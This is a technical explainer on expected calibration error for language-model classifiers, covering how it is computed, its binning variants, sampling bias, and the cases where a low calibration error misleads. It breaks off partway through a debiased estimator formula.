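# Expected calibration error and the reliability of language-model confidence: what studies of pre-trained models recommend and how far it carries over

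## What does it mean for a model's confidence to be reliable?

A text classifier picks one label for a piece of text from a fixed list, such as positive or negative for a film review, or one of four options for an exam question. Classifiers built on language models (neural networks trained on large amounts of text) also give each label a probability. The model's confidence is the probability it gives to the label it picks. Users can act on this confidence, for instance by accepting high-confidence answers and checking the rest by hand, but this only works if the confidence agrees with how often the model is right. That agreement is called calibration. The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error (ECE), an average gap between confidence and accuracy.

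Xiao, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Pre-trained Language Models*, give the example of a system that helps doctors with diagnosis and assigns a probability of 0.9 to a patient being healthy. One patient's outcome can't confirm that number, so we have to count how many of all the patients given 0.9 are healthy. If about 90 in every 100 are, a doctor can treat 0.9 as the chance that such a patient is healthy. If only 70 are, a doctor who reads 0.9 as a one-in-ten risk of illness will send home three times as many ill people as expected.

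### From a text to a probability

The first part of such a system is an encoder, a network that turns the text into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. A much smaller network, the classifier, takes the vector and produces one score for each label. These scores are the logits. They can take any value, positive or negative, and a function named softmax converts them into probabilities that add up to 1:

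$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where $z_k$ is the logit of label $k$. Suppose "healthy" has a logit of 2.2 and "ill" a logit of 0. Since $e^{2.2}$ is about 9 and $e^0$ is 1, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, and the confidence is 0.9. Now double both logits. "Healthy" is still the answer, but the confidence rises to 0.99. The scale of the logits can therefore change the confidence a great deal without changing a single answer, which matters later.

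The encoder gets most of its abilities from pre-training. *BERT* (2018), which introduced the best-known encoder, describes how to do this by hiding some of the words in a text and training the network to fill them in from the context on both sides. This needs no human labels, so the supply of training text is enormous. Fine-tuning then adds the small classifier and continues training, usually of the encoder and the classifier together, on labelled examples of one task. This second stage can be quite short. *Large-Scale Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis with Reasoning-Infused LLMs* (2026) adapted ModernBERT, a recent encoder with 395 million parameters, to five classes of sentiment in three passes over the labelled data.

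That paper used an encoder because generative models with billions of parameters can require too many resources where efficiency matters. Performance on classification is another reason to keep using encoders. *NeoMME* (2026) summarises a comparison of encoders and generative models with matched shapes, data and training. The encoders did better at classification, and the generative models did better at producing text.

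Generative models, the kind behind chatbots, process each word using only the text before it, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains, and they predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). A model with only this pre-training is called a base model. Given a question, it continues the text, but not necessarily with an answer. Developers turn it into an instruction-tuned model by training it on examples of requests with good responses, and then usually by reinforcement learning, which shifts the model towards responses that earn a high score. Neither kind needs a separate classifier to answer multiple-choice questions. Researchers can take the probabilities of the option letters as the next token and rescale them to add up to 1, as Grimbly (2026) did in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*. The result has the same form as a classifier's output, although the network was trained differently.

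### The formal definition

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, gave the definition that the later studies of encoders take over. Write $\hat{Y}$ for the label the model picks, $Y$ for the true label and $C$ for the confidence. The model is perfectly calibrated if

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid C = c) = c \quad \text{for every } c \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

A model's confidence is reliable if, among the answers with confidence $c$, the share that is right equals $c$. No finite test can check this exactly, because confidence varies continuously and few predictions share the same value. Researchers therefore group predictions with similar confidence, and ECE is computed from these groups.

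Calibration is defined over a population of cases, so a model can be calibrated for one population and badly calibrated for another. Studies therefore distinguish in-domain test data, which come from the same source as the training data, from out-of-domain data, which have the same labels but come from a different source. For example, Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned sentiment classifiers on film reviews, then tested them on other film reviews and on restaurant reviews.

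Calibration can be much worse on data unlike what a model was trained on. Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, fine-tuned RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, to choose the most plausible continuation of a sentence. In-domain, it was right 82% of the time, with an ECE of 0.018. On a deliberately harder set from another source, its accuracy fell to 42% and its ECE rose to 0.119. Its confidence also fell, but not enough to match the drop in accuracy. Medical researchers have long known about the same problem. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) note in *Calibration* that a risk model developed where a disease is common may systematically overestimate the risk where the disease is rarer.

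### Calibration, accuracy and ranking

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right, regardless of confidence. Discrimination is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A perfect ranking scores 1, and one no better than chance scores 0.5. The table shows three invented models, each answering 100 four-option questions and each good at only one of these properties.

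| Good at | Right answers | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Average confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| Calibration | 30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.5 |
| Ranking | 30 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 1 |

In Grimbly's example, the calibrated model's confidence is exactly right on average but doesn't help in deciding which 30 answers to keep. The same problem can arise in diagnosis. If 90 of every 100 patients are healthy, a program that prints "healthy, 0.9" for everyone is 90% accurate and perfectly calibrated, but it identifies none of the ill patients. *Diagnostic Uncertainty Calibration* (2020) makes the general point that a predictor that always outputs the overall class frequencies is perfectly calibrated.

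Real systems can also rank cases well but give poorly calibrated probabilities. Van Calster and colleagues describe two formulas for the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, which an earlier study had compared on 2 million British patients. They rank patients almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.771 for the first and 0.776 for the second. A comparison on ranking alone would slightly favor the second formula, which is the worse one because it overestimates risk. At a treatment threshold of 20%, it selects 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, while the first formula, which is well calibrated, selects 110.

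Accuracy is no better as a guide. Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, put multiple-choice questions from medicine to six generative models, since superseded, and asked them to rate their own answers from 0 to 100. Gemini 2.5 came second in accuracy, at 90.4%, and fifth in calibration, with an ECE of 0.094. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was third in accuracy and had the lowest ECE, 0.060. (A self-reported number is a different thing from a softmax probability, and some of the spread may come from how each model uses the scale.)

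Mediocre ranking also makes a well-calibrated model's confidence less useful in practice. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, simulated a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate and an AUROC of 0.71, a value they consider typical of factual question answering. Withholding enough low-confidence answers to reduce errors to 5% meant also withholding 52% of the correct answers. Improving calibration does not reliably improve ranking, or the reverse. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) found that the correlation between ECE and AUROC was generally low, sometimes close to zero.

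### Why training should produce calibrated probabilities

Classifiers usually learn by minimising cross-entropy. On a single example, this loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct label, so it is near zero when that probability is near 1 and grows without limit as it approaches 0.

Take a group of patients whose records give the network no way to tell them apart, and of whom 90% are healthy. If the network outputs probability $p$ for "healthy", its average loss on the group is

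$$L(p) = -0.9 \ln p - 0.1 \ln(1-p).$$

When the true frequency is 0.9, an output of 0.7 gives an expected loss of 0.441, an output of 0.9 gives 0.325, and an output of 0.99 gives 0.470. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the minimum is at exactly 0.9, and the same calculation works for any other true frequency. A loss with this property is called a proper scoring rule. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between probabilities and outcomes, is another. So a network that reached the lowest possible expected loss would output the true probabilities, which are calibrated by definition.

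No real network gets that far, but calibration may not require it. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (2023), by Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, shows that, with two labels, a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no remapping of its outputs would lower the expected loss. For example, if cases with an output of 0.9 turn out positive only 80% of the time, replacing every 0.9 with 0.8 lowers the loss. A large network can represent such a remapping with a few extra layers, so thorough training ought to have found the improvement already.

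A more rigid model may be unable to make the correction. Błasiok and colleagues give a counterexample in which the true probability rises in steps from 0 to 0.5 to 1 along a single input variable. Logistic regression can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve, so it is badly miscalibrated even though it minimises a proper loss.

### Why networks become overconfident anyway

Calibration depends on the expected loss on new cases, while training lowers the loss on the labelled examples. A flexible network can learn to classify all of those examples correctly. After that, its accuracy on the training data is 1, and the loss keeps falling as its confidence moves towards 1.

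With the earlier numbers, a gap of 2.2 between the two logits gives a loss of 0.105 on a training example that the network already gets right, and doubling the gap to 4.4 cuts the loss to 0.012. Suppose the network has the same gap of 2.2 on new patients and is right about 90% of them. Doubling the gap then raises the average loss from 0.325 to 0.452. The network gives the same answers as before, but its confidence has risen from 0.90 to 0.99, and you could not tell from the training data alone that its loss on new patients had increased.

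Training also has no natural point at which it stops raising the model's confidence. *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (2020) points out that cross-entropy on the training set reaches its minimum only when every correct label has probability 1, which would require infinitely large weights. *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* (2022) tracked the overall size of the logits during training and found that it kept growing.

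Models much simpler than large networks can also be overconfident. *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (2021) analyses plain logistic regression mathematically and finds that it is overconfident by an amount proportional to the number of input variables divided by the number of training examples.

In 2005, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that neural networks were typically well calibrated on tasks with two labels. A 2017 paper by Guo and colleagues made overconfidence a standard concern. It compared an old design, LeNet, with a modern one, ResNet, on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. The 5-layer LeNet had an ECE of 0.049. The 110-layer ResNet was more accurate, but its ECE was 0.165 and its average confidence was well above its accuracy.

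In further experiments, Guo and colleagues found that ECE grew as they made networks deeper or wider and fell when they used more weight decay, a penalty on large weights. They said they could not claim causality for any of these design choices. Late in the training of one ResNet, the cross-entropy on test images got worse while the error rate improved from 29% to 27%. A developer watching only the error rate would have had reason to keep training, and would have ended up with worse probabilities. Most of their evidence came from images, but they also tested text classifiers, which had ECEs between 0.009 and 0.080.

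None of those text classifiers was a pre-trained encoder. Desai and Durrett compared two pre-trained encoders, BERT and RoBERTa, which have over 100 million parameters each, with two much smaller networks that had no comparable pre-training. BERT and RoBERTa were better calibrated on the sentence-continuation task, with in-domain ECEs of 0.025 and 0.018, against 0.060 and 0.070 for the smaller networks. But on a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the smallest network had the lowest ECE.

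Błasiok and colleagues offer a plausible reason why network size alone does not determine whether a model is calibrated. Older image classifiers fitted small datasets exactly, so their training loss was a poor guide to their loss on new cases. With massive datasets the two losses nearly coincide, and lowering one lowers the other. This explanation fits base models well. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) likewise predicts calibration for models trained with cross-entropy, but gives no reason to expect it after reinforcement learning. A fine-tuned encoder falls between the small-data and massive-data cases, since its pre-training used a vast amount of text and its fine-tuning makes several passes over a far smaller set of labels. Theory does not predict which stage has more influence on calibration, so someone had to measure it.

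Xiao and colleagues (2022) compared 120 pipelines of this kind. They recommended encoding the text with ELECTRA, an encoder pre-trained to detect replaced words, and choosing the larger version of an encoder where resources allow. They also recommended fine-tuning with focal loss, a variant of cross-entropy that puts less weight on examples the model already gets right, and then correcting the confidence with temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one fitted number.

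## How is expected calibration error computed?

ECE estimates how far a model departs from perfect calibration on average:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,|P(\hat{Y}=Y \mid C) - C|\,\big]$$

The average covers all of the model's predictions, so the confidence levels the model uses most often have the most weight. In practice, the calculation groups predictions with similar confidence into bins.

Researchers usually credit ECE to Pakdaman Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht's *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning* (2015), although they had already defined it in *Binary Classifier Calibration* (2014). They worked on binary classifiers and used ten bins. Guo and colleagues applied ECE to any number of labels in 2017, and *VOLTA* (2026) credits that work with making it popular for neural networks.

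### The calculation

1. Run the model on labelled test examples. For each one, record the confidence and whether the answer was right. (With free-text answers, someone first has to decide what counts as right.)
2. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into $K$ bins of equal width, and put each prediction in the bin that contains its confidence. With ten bins, a confidence of 0.83 goes into the bin from 0.8 to 0.9.
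3. For each bin, work out the accuracy and the mean confidence.
4. Take the absolute gap between the two, multiply it by the bin's share of all predictions, and add up the results.

As a formula,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{|B_k|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_k) - \text{conf}(B_k)\big|$$

where $B_k$ is the set of predictions in bin $k$, $|B_k|$ is their number and $N$ is the total. Empty bins add nothing.

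Suppose a model makes 100 predictions, which fall into three of ten bins:

| Bin | Predictions | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 60 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.042 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 30 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 10 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.005 |

The last column adds up to 0.062, which is the ECE. The largest gap, 0.07, is the maximum calibration error, which Pakdaman Naeini and colleagues introduced alongside ECE.

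Over all 100 predictions, the mean confidence is 0.862 and the accuracy is 0.81, a difference of 0.052. This is smaller than the ECE of 0.062 because the model is underconfident in the lowest bin, which partly offsets its overconfidence in the other two. ECE uses the absolute gap in each bin, so gaps in different bins can't offset each other. But this also means ECE has no sign, so you can't tell from it alone whether the model is overconfident or underconfident.

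### Reliability diagrams

A reliability diagram plots the same bins, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated model's points would lie on the diagonal. The example gives three points, at (0.97, 0.90), (0.75, 0.70) and (0.55, 0.60). The first two lie below the diagonal, where a model is overconfident, and the third lies above it. Each point's vertical distance from the diagonal is that bin's gap, and the largest gap is the maximum calibration error.

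Many diagrams show bars over the bins instead of points, which makes the gaps harder to read. In the example, the top bin's midpoint is 0.95, so measuring from the midpoint would give a gap of 0.05 instead of 0.07.

You also can't read ECE off the diagram, because it doesn't show how many predictions each bin holds, as Guo and colleagues point out. If the top bin held 10 predictions and the lowest held 60, the three points would stay where they are, but the ECE would be 0.052 and the model would be slightly underconfident overall, with a mean confidence of 0.652 and an accuracy of 0.66. Guo and colleagues added this information for two of their networks by drawing a histogram of confidence above each diagram.

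### How many bins, and where do they end?

Xiao and colleagues used ten bins of equal width, while Guo and colleagues used 15. Often, some bins must stay empty. For example, a sentiment classifier with two labels always gives the more probable label a probability of at least 0.5, so it effectively uses only five of the ten bins.

The number of bins can matter a great deal when the test set is small. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) gives a toy example in which a classifier labels nine inputs as cat, dog or toad. Its six right answers have confidences of 0.58, 0.64, 0.70, 0.78, 0.83 and 0.85, and its three wrong ones have 0.51, 0.63 and 0.92. The ECE is 0.104 with five equal-width bins and 0.176 with ten, mostly because the wrong answer at 0.92 is no longer in the same bin as the right answers at 0.83 and 0.85.

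The treatment of bin edges also affects ECE. The 0.176 follows the convention of Guo and colleagues, who put a value on an edge in the lower bin. Moving the answer at exactly 0.70 into the bin above raises the ECE to 0.236, though one prediction has far less influence in a test set of thousands. Splitting bins, as in the change from five to ten, can raise ECE or leave it the same but never lower it, because gaps that used to offset each other now count separately. More bins also mean fewer predictions in each, which makes the gaps noisier. Putting all predictions in one bin gives the difference between overall confidence and overall accuracy, which is 0.052 in the example with 100 predictions.

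Bins can also have varying widths but hold equal numbers of predictions. Neural networks tend to be very confident, so with equal-width bins, one or two often contribute most of the ECE, as Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019) note in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*. Equal-count bins are narrower where predictions are dense, so they give more detail there. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification*, which tests a screening model on tissue images from several centres, uses 15 equal-count bins to avoid empty ones at high confidence. Because ECE depends on the binning, the study also reports the slope of a regression fitted without bins. The slope is 1 for a calibrated model and below 1 for an overconfident one.

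Nixon and colleagues checked how much the number of bins affects comparisons by ranking several recalibration methods, which adjust a trained model's probabilities, using 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 bins. The rank correlation, which would be 1 if the order never changed, averaged 0.59 for measures with equal-count bins and only 0.37 for those with equal-width bins. On the nine toy predictions, three equal-count bins give an ECE of 0.244, more than twice Pavlovic's number.

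### The top answer or every answer?

In the original two-outcome version, Pakdaman Naeini and colleagues binned the probability of the positive outcome and compared it with the share of positive cases, so a confident "no" went into a low bin. Guo and colleagues instead binned the model's confidence in its chosen answer, which put a confident "no" in the same high bin as a confident "yes".

The two versions can give different results for the same predictions. Suppose a diagnostic model gives 100 patients a 0.95 probability of illness and another 100 a probability of 0.05. In the first group 90 are ill, and in the second nobody is. In the original version, the gap is 0.05 in both groups, so the ECE is 0.05. In the version of Guo and colleagues, which uses the model's confidence in its top answer, all 200 answers have a confidence of 0.95 and 190 of them are right, so the ECE is 0 even though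 the model overstates the risk of illness in both groups.

With more than two labels, the top-answer version also ignores the probabilities of the labels the model didn't pick. Nixon and colleagues point out that a physician may care a lot about the second or third most likely disease. Pavlovic describes two models for a self-driving car that give "no creature" the same top probability but split the rest differently between "person" and "animal". Top-answer ECE treats these outputs as identical, although the car might need to respond to them differently.

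Class-wise calibration is stricter and covers these cases. For every label, among inputs to which the model gives that label a probability of $q$, a share $q$ must have the label. Multi-class calibration is stricter still and applies to the whole list of probabilities. For example, among inputs with the output (0.1, 0.2, 0.7), 10% must have the first label, 20% the second and 70% the third. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) ranks top-answer calibration as the weakest of the three and the easiest to achieve.

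Nixon and colleagues proposed static calibration error to measure class-wise calibration. It bins the probabilities of each label separately, computes an ECE for each label and averages over the $L$ labels:

$$\text{SCE} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{|B_{kl}|}{N}\,\big|\text{freq}(B_{kl}) - \text{conf}(B_{kl})\big|$$

Here $B_{kl}$ is the set of predictions whose probability for label $l$ falls in bin $k$, $\text{conf}$ is their mean probability for $l$, and $\text{freq}$ is the fraction whose true label is $l$. In Pavlovic's example, four of the nine inputs have a probability of "cat" below 0.2. Their mean probability is 0.05, but one of the four is a cat, so the frequency is 0.25. The gap of about 0.2 counts toward the static error for "cat".

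Static error has its own drawback when there are many labels, because most of the probabilities, and so most of the gaps, are then close to zero. Since both the probabilities and the true frequencies add up to 1 across the labels, static error cannot exceed $2/L$. This limit is 0.5 for a four-option question but only 0.002 for a classifier with 1,000 labels, however bad its probabilities are. As one remedy, Nixon and colleagues describe leaving out probabilities below a threshold such as 0.01.

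They also tried a compromise that keeps only the top answers but computes the error separately for each label before averaging. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, an image classifier had an ordinary ECE of 0.067 and a label-by-label ECE of 0.224. Some of this difference may be noise, since the label-by-label calculation spreads the same test images over 1,000 sets of bins.

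### Absolute, squared or largest gaps

Root-mean-square calibration error squares each gap, takes the weighted average and then takes the square root:

$$\text{RMSCE} = \sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{|B_k|}{N}\big(\text{acc}(B_k) - \text{conf}(B_k)\big)^2}$$

Squaring gives large gaps more influence. The model with 100 predictions has a root-mean-square error of 0.063, almost the same as its ECE, because its gaps are all similar in size. Another model might be perfectly calibrated on 90 predictions and have a gap of 0.2 on the other 10. Its root-mean-square error would also be 0.063, but its ECE would be only 0.020.

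Maximum calibration error uses only the worst bin. Guo and colleagues suggest it for high-risk applications, where the worst case matters most. It can be erratic, though, because the worst bin may hold very few predictions. One of their image classifiers had an ECE of 0.046 and a maximum error of 0.338. After they recalibrated it with the binning method of Pakdaman Naeini and colleagues, its ECE fell to 0.005 but its maximum error rose to 0.726. They concluded that maximum error seems very sensitive to the binning and is less suited to small test sets.

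The table lists the main variants and the value each gives for Pavlovic's nine predictions. The equal-width rows use five bins and the equal-count rows use three.

| Measure | Probabilities used | Bins | How the gaps combine | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected (ECE) | Top answer | Equal width | Weighted average | 0.104 |
| Maximum | Top answer | Equal width | Largest gap | 0.200 |
| Root-mean-square | Top answer | Equal count | Root of the average square | 0.247 |
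| Class-wise (static) | Every label | Equal width | Weighted average, then average over labels | 0.239 |
| Adaptive | Every label | Equal count | Average over bins and labels | 0.201 |

The names of these measures are not fully standard. Nixon and colleagues use "adaptive calibration error" for the measure in the last row, but *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) describes an adaptive ECE that uses equal-count bins and only the top answer. Software can also differ from the published definitions. According to *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (2022), a widely used implementation of static calibration error aggregates over the labels, whereas the published definition treats each label separately.

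### Why numbers from different variants can't be compared

All of these measures are zero for a perfectly calibrated model with unlimited test data, but their nonzero values are on different scales. One measure can't be converted into another, because each discards different information about the predictions.

The choice of calibration measure can even change which model ranks higher. Nixon and colleagues combined five two-way choices (equal width or equal count, top answer or all, labels pooled or separate, with or without a threshold, absolute or squared gaps) into 32 measures. They used each measure to rank eight recalibration methods on the same image classifier. Temperature scaling came first under ordinary ECE, fourth under static error and fifth under root-mean-square error. A method that corrects each label's bins separately came first under static and adaptive error, sixth under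 ECE and last under root-mean-square error.

Numbers from the same paper can be incompatible too. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports both ECE and root-mean-square error for generative models on exam questions in 42 languages. For one instruction-tuned model, the ECE is 0.317 and the root-mean-square error is 0.071. If both were computed from the same bins and confidences, the root-mean-square error could not be the smaller of the two, because the root of an average square is never smaller than the average. The two numbers must therefore come from different bins or different probabilities, so they don't show that the model is well calibrated by one measure and badly calibrated by the other.

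Xiao and colleagues used the same settings for all of their pipelines, so their ECEs are comparable with one another. Comparing one of them with a 15-bin ECE from another paper is riskier, because the binning alone could produce a difference of 0.01, even with the same model and data.

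## When does a low calibration error mislead?

Suppose 70% of the film reviews in a test set are positive. A program that answers "positive, 0.7" for every review without reading it has an ECE of 0, but it is useless because it can't tell a positive review from a negative one.

### Calibration and refinement

The Brier score does catch this problem. Write $f$ for the predicted probability of "positive", $Y$ for the outcome (1 if the review is positive, 0 if not) and $C$ for the true share of positive reviews among those with the same prediction. The score then splits into two parts:

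$$\mathbb{E}[(f-Y)^2] = \mathbb{E}[(f-C)^2] + \mathbb{E}[C(1-C)]$$

The first term is a squared calibration error. The second, usually called refinement, is the uncertainty that remains among cases with the same prediction. It is zero if the cases that share a prediction are always all positive or all negative.

Unlike the constant program, a second program reads the reviews, but it is overconfident. It gives a 0.97 probability of being positive to three quarters of the reviews, of which 90% are positive, and 0.03 to the rest, of which 10% are positive.

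| Output | ECE | Calibration term | Refinement term | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| 0.97 or 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.005 | 0.090 | 0.095 |

The constant program has the better ECE but a much worse Brier score. Recalibration can remove only the calibration term of the Brier score. Replacing 0.97 with 0.9 and 0.03 with 0.1 would lower the second program's Brier score to 0.090, but no adjustment to a constant 0.7 can separate good reviews from bad ones. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applies the same split to any proper scoring rule. With cross-entropy, the constant program scores 0.611 and the other 0.378.

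*Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) notes that when accuracy is high, uniformly high confidence can give a deceptively low ECE. A model that is right on 96% of questions and gives every answer a confidence of 0.98 has an ECE of only 0.02, but you can't tell from its confidence which 4% of its answers are wrong.

Training methods can also do better on ECE than on ranking. *CALIBER* (2026) trains language models to give calibrated confidence before and after reasoning. Its 7-billion-parameter model had a lower ECE than the strongest competing method on all four benchmarks, but had the best or joint-best AUROC on only two.

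### Small test sets inflate ECE

Even a perfectly calibrated model almost never has a measured ECE of 0. Take a bin of $n$ predictions, all with confidence $p$, from a model that is right with probability exactly $p$. The share of right answers in the sample still varies by chance, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. ECE counts a deviation in either direction as a positive gap, and for a roughly normal distribution the average size of a deviation is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ times the standard deviation. The expected gap is therefore

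$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{\pi n}}$$

Even if a model is perfectly calibrated, a bin of 50 predictions made with 80% confidence will show an average gap of 0.045 between accuracy and confidence, because the sample is small. Averaging over more bins doesn't remove this error, because expected calibration error (ECE) uses absolute gaps, which can't cancel. For example, if a perfectly calibrated two-label classifier made 500 predictions, spread evenly over five bins between 0.5 and 1, its ECE would average about 0.032. With 5,000 predictions, the average would be 0.010.

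Sampling noise inflates the measured gap between confidence and accuracy most for the best-calibrated models. If the 50 predictions have a confidence of 0.85 and a true accuracy of 0.8, the real gap is 0.05, but the expected measured gap is 0.062. A perfectly calibrated model would have an expected measured gap of 0.045, so the measured difference between the two models averages only a third of the real one. With a real gap of 0.2, the inflation is negligible.

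Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated models with known calibration errors to find out how much data a test needs. Detecting an error of 0.02 took more than 10,000 examples, and with fewer than 500, only errors above 0.10 showed up reliably. (They used root-mean-square error and spread the confidences evenly between 0 and 1, so the exact requirements will differ for other models.)

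The noise also depends on how confident the answers are. *TypedBench* (2026) tests decision models, which return a probability for each option in a fixed list without writing text. With 500 items per question, the ECE expected from noise alone ranged from 0.002 on questions where answers were nearly certain to 0.049 on questions where the probabilities were widely spread. An ECE of 0.04 would therefore be strong evidence of miscalibration on the first kind of question, but no evidence of it on the second.

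Some published comparisons use far fewer items. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) measured how a language model's calibration changed with the amount of reasoning it did, using about 40 to 50 valid answers per condition. The ECE was 0.044 without reasoning and 0.050 with a medium amount, and the second figure had a standard deviation of 0.049 across runs. The paper rightly treats the two as indistinguishable. Even a perfectly calibrated model with 80% accuracy would have an average ECE of 0.048 on 45 answers in a single bin.

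*The Confidence Trap* (2026) shows the effect of sample size on real data by drawing subsets from 771 sentences that test language models for gender bias. The mean ECE was 0.263 with 50 sentences and 0.240 with 500. The smaller subsets inflated ECE only modestly because the model is badly calibrated. The standard deviation fell from 0.038 to 0.008, but the second figure is too low because subsets of 500 out of 771 share most of their sentences.

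The test sets of Xiao and colleagues range from 4,908 to 19,000 examples. With 4,908 predictions spread evenly over five bins, noise alone would give an ECE of 0.010, and probably less for fine-tuned encoders, whose confidences tend to be close to 1. Differences of several hundredths between pipelines are too large for this noise to explain, but differences of a few thousandths deserve little weight. Xiao and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with different random seeds, but this doesn't remove the inflation in ECE, because every run uses the same test set.

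### Errors can cancel inside a bin

Binning can also make ECE too low. Suppose a bin holds 40 predictions with confidence 0.82, all of them right, and 40 with confidence 0.88, of which 28 are right. The bin's mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.85, so it adds nothing to ECE. But the model is underconfident by 0.18 on the first 40 predictions and overconfident by 0.18 on the other 40.

Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) proved in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* that, for any choice of bins and any model whose outputs vary continuously, there is a population on which the binned calibration error is 0 and the true error is at least 0.49. With unlimited data, the binned error never exceeds the true error.

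They also looked for hidden error in a real image classifier, which they had recalibrated by fitting a smooth curve to its confidences. The calibration error on 25,000 ImageNet photographs was about 0.02 with 15 bins, the number Guo and colleagues had used, and at least twice that with finer bins. Finer bins hold fewer photographs, so noise may explain part of the increase.

There is no safe number of bins. Roelofs and colleagues found that the best number grows with the size of the test set. It also depends on the true calibration curve, which the test is meant to estimate.

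### Why a tiny change can make ECE jump

Even with unlimited data and no bins, a small change in a model's predictions can change its ECE a lot. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with two equally common inputs, one always negative and the other always positive. A model that gives both a 0.5 probability of being positive is perfectly calibrated, so its ECE is 0. If the predictions change to 0.49 for the negative input and 0.51 for the positive one, ECE jumps to 0.49, because each prediction now applies to only one input and is 0.49 away from the truth.

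The ECE then depends on the number of bins. If we bin the probability of "positive" into an even number of equal-width bins, an edge falls at 0.5 and separates the two predictions, which gives an ECE of 0.49. With an odd number of equal-width bins, unless they are extremely narrow, both predictions fall into the middle bin and the ECE is 0.

The jump makes some sense, because the changed model separates the two inputs perfectly but its confidence is far too low, so recalibration could make it perfect. But its predictions are only 0.01 away from calibrated ones. Błasiok and colleagues argue that a calibration measure should track this distance, which is the smallest average change that would make the predictions perfectly calibrated. True ECE is never smaller than this distance, so a low true ECE guarantees that a model is close to calibrated. Some binned versions of ECE don't provide this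 guarantee.

Chidambaram, Lee and colleagues (2024) showed in *How Flawed Is ECE?* that the jumps occur exactly where a model gives the same probability to inputs on which its errors partly cancel, as with the two inputs at 0.5. From such a point, a tiny change can raise ECE sharply but can't lower it sharply.

To test whether the jumps in binned ECE matter in practice, one study added random noise to the logits before measuring calibration, which makes the measure change smoothly with the model. On standard image classifiers, the smoothed values were almost identical to ordinary binned ECE, so the jumps probably don't matter much for classifiers whose confidences vary continuously. They could matter more for models that state their confidence in round numbers, because many answers can share a value such as 0.9 that lies exactly on a bin edge.

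### Calibrated on average, miscalibrated for a group

Calibration errors can also cancel between groups of people. Suppose a diagnostic model has a confidence of 0.8 for every patient but is right for 90% of younger patients and 70% of older ones. If the two groups are equally large, the overall accuracy is 0.8 and the ECE is 0. More data or finer bins wouldn't reveal the difference, because all the predictions have the same confidence. Doctors treating older patients would see three wrong diagnoses in ten when they expect two.

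The hidden error can show up in the ECE when the population changes. In a hospital where 80% of patients are older, the same model is right 74% of the time, and its ECE is 0.06.

Multicalibration is a stricter standard that requires calibration within each of many overlapping groups. Błasiok and colleagues mention it as a notion of group fairness. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a version for language models in which the model itself sorts examples into groups by answering yes-or-no questions about their attributes.

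Checking groups separately brings back the problem of small samples. If a test set has 950 examples from one group and 50 from another, and the model is perfectly calibrated for both at a confidence of 0.8, the expected ECEs are 0.010 and 0.045. The model would appear much worse calibrated for the smaller group only because that group has fewer examples. *The Confidence Trap* warns that calibration-based measures of gender bias become unreliable in this way when there are few examples.

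### Better estimators

The simplest improvement is to use equal-count bins. These consistently gave less biased estimates than equal-width bins in simulations by Roelofs and colleagues that imitated ten real image classifiers.

A second option is to subtract the noise. Kumar and colleagues took this debiased estimator from weather forecasting:

$$\sum_{k}\frac{|B_k|}{N}\left[\big(\text{acc}(B_k)-\text{conf}(B_k)\big)^2-\frac{\text{acc}(B_k)\,(1-\text{acc}(B_k))}{|B_k|-1}\right]$$

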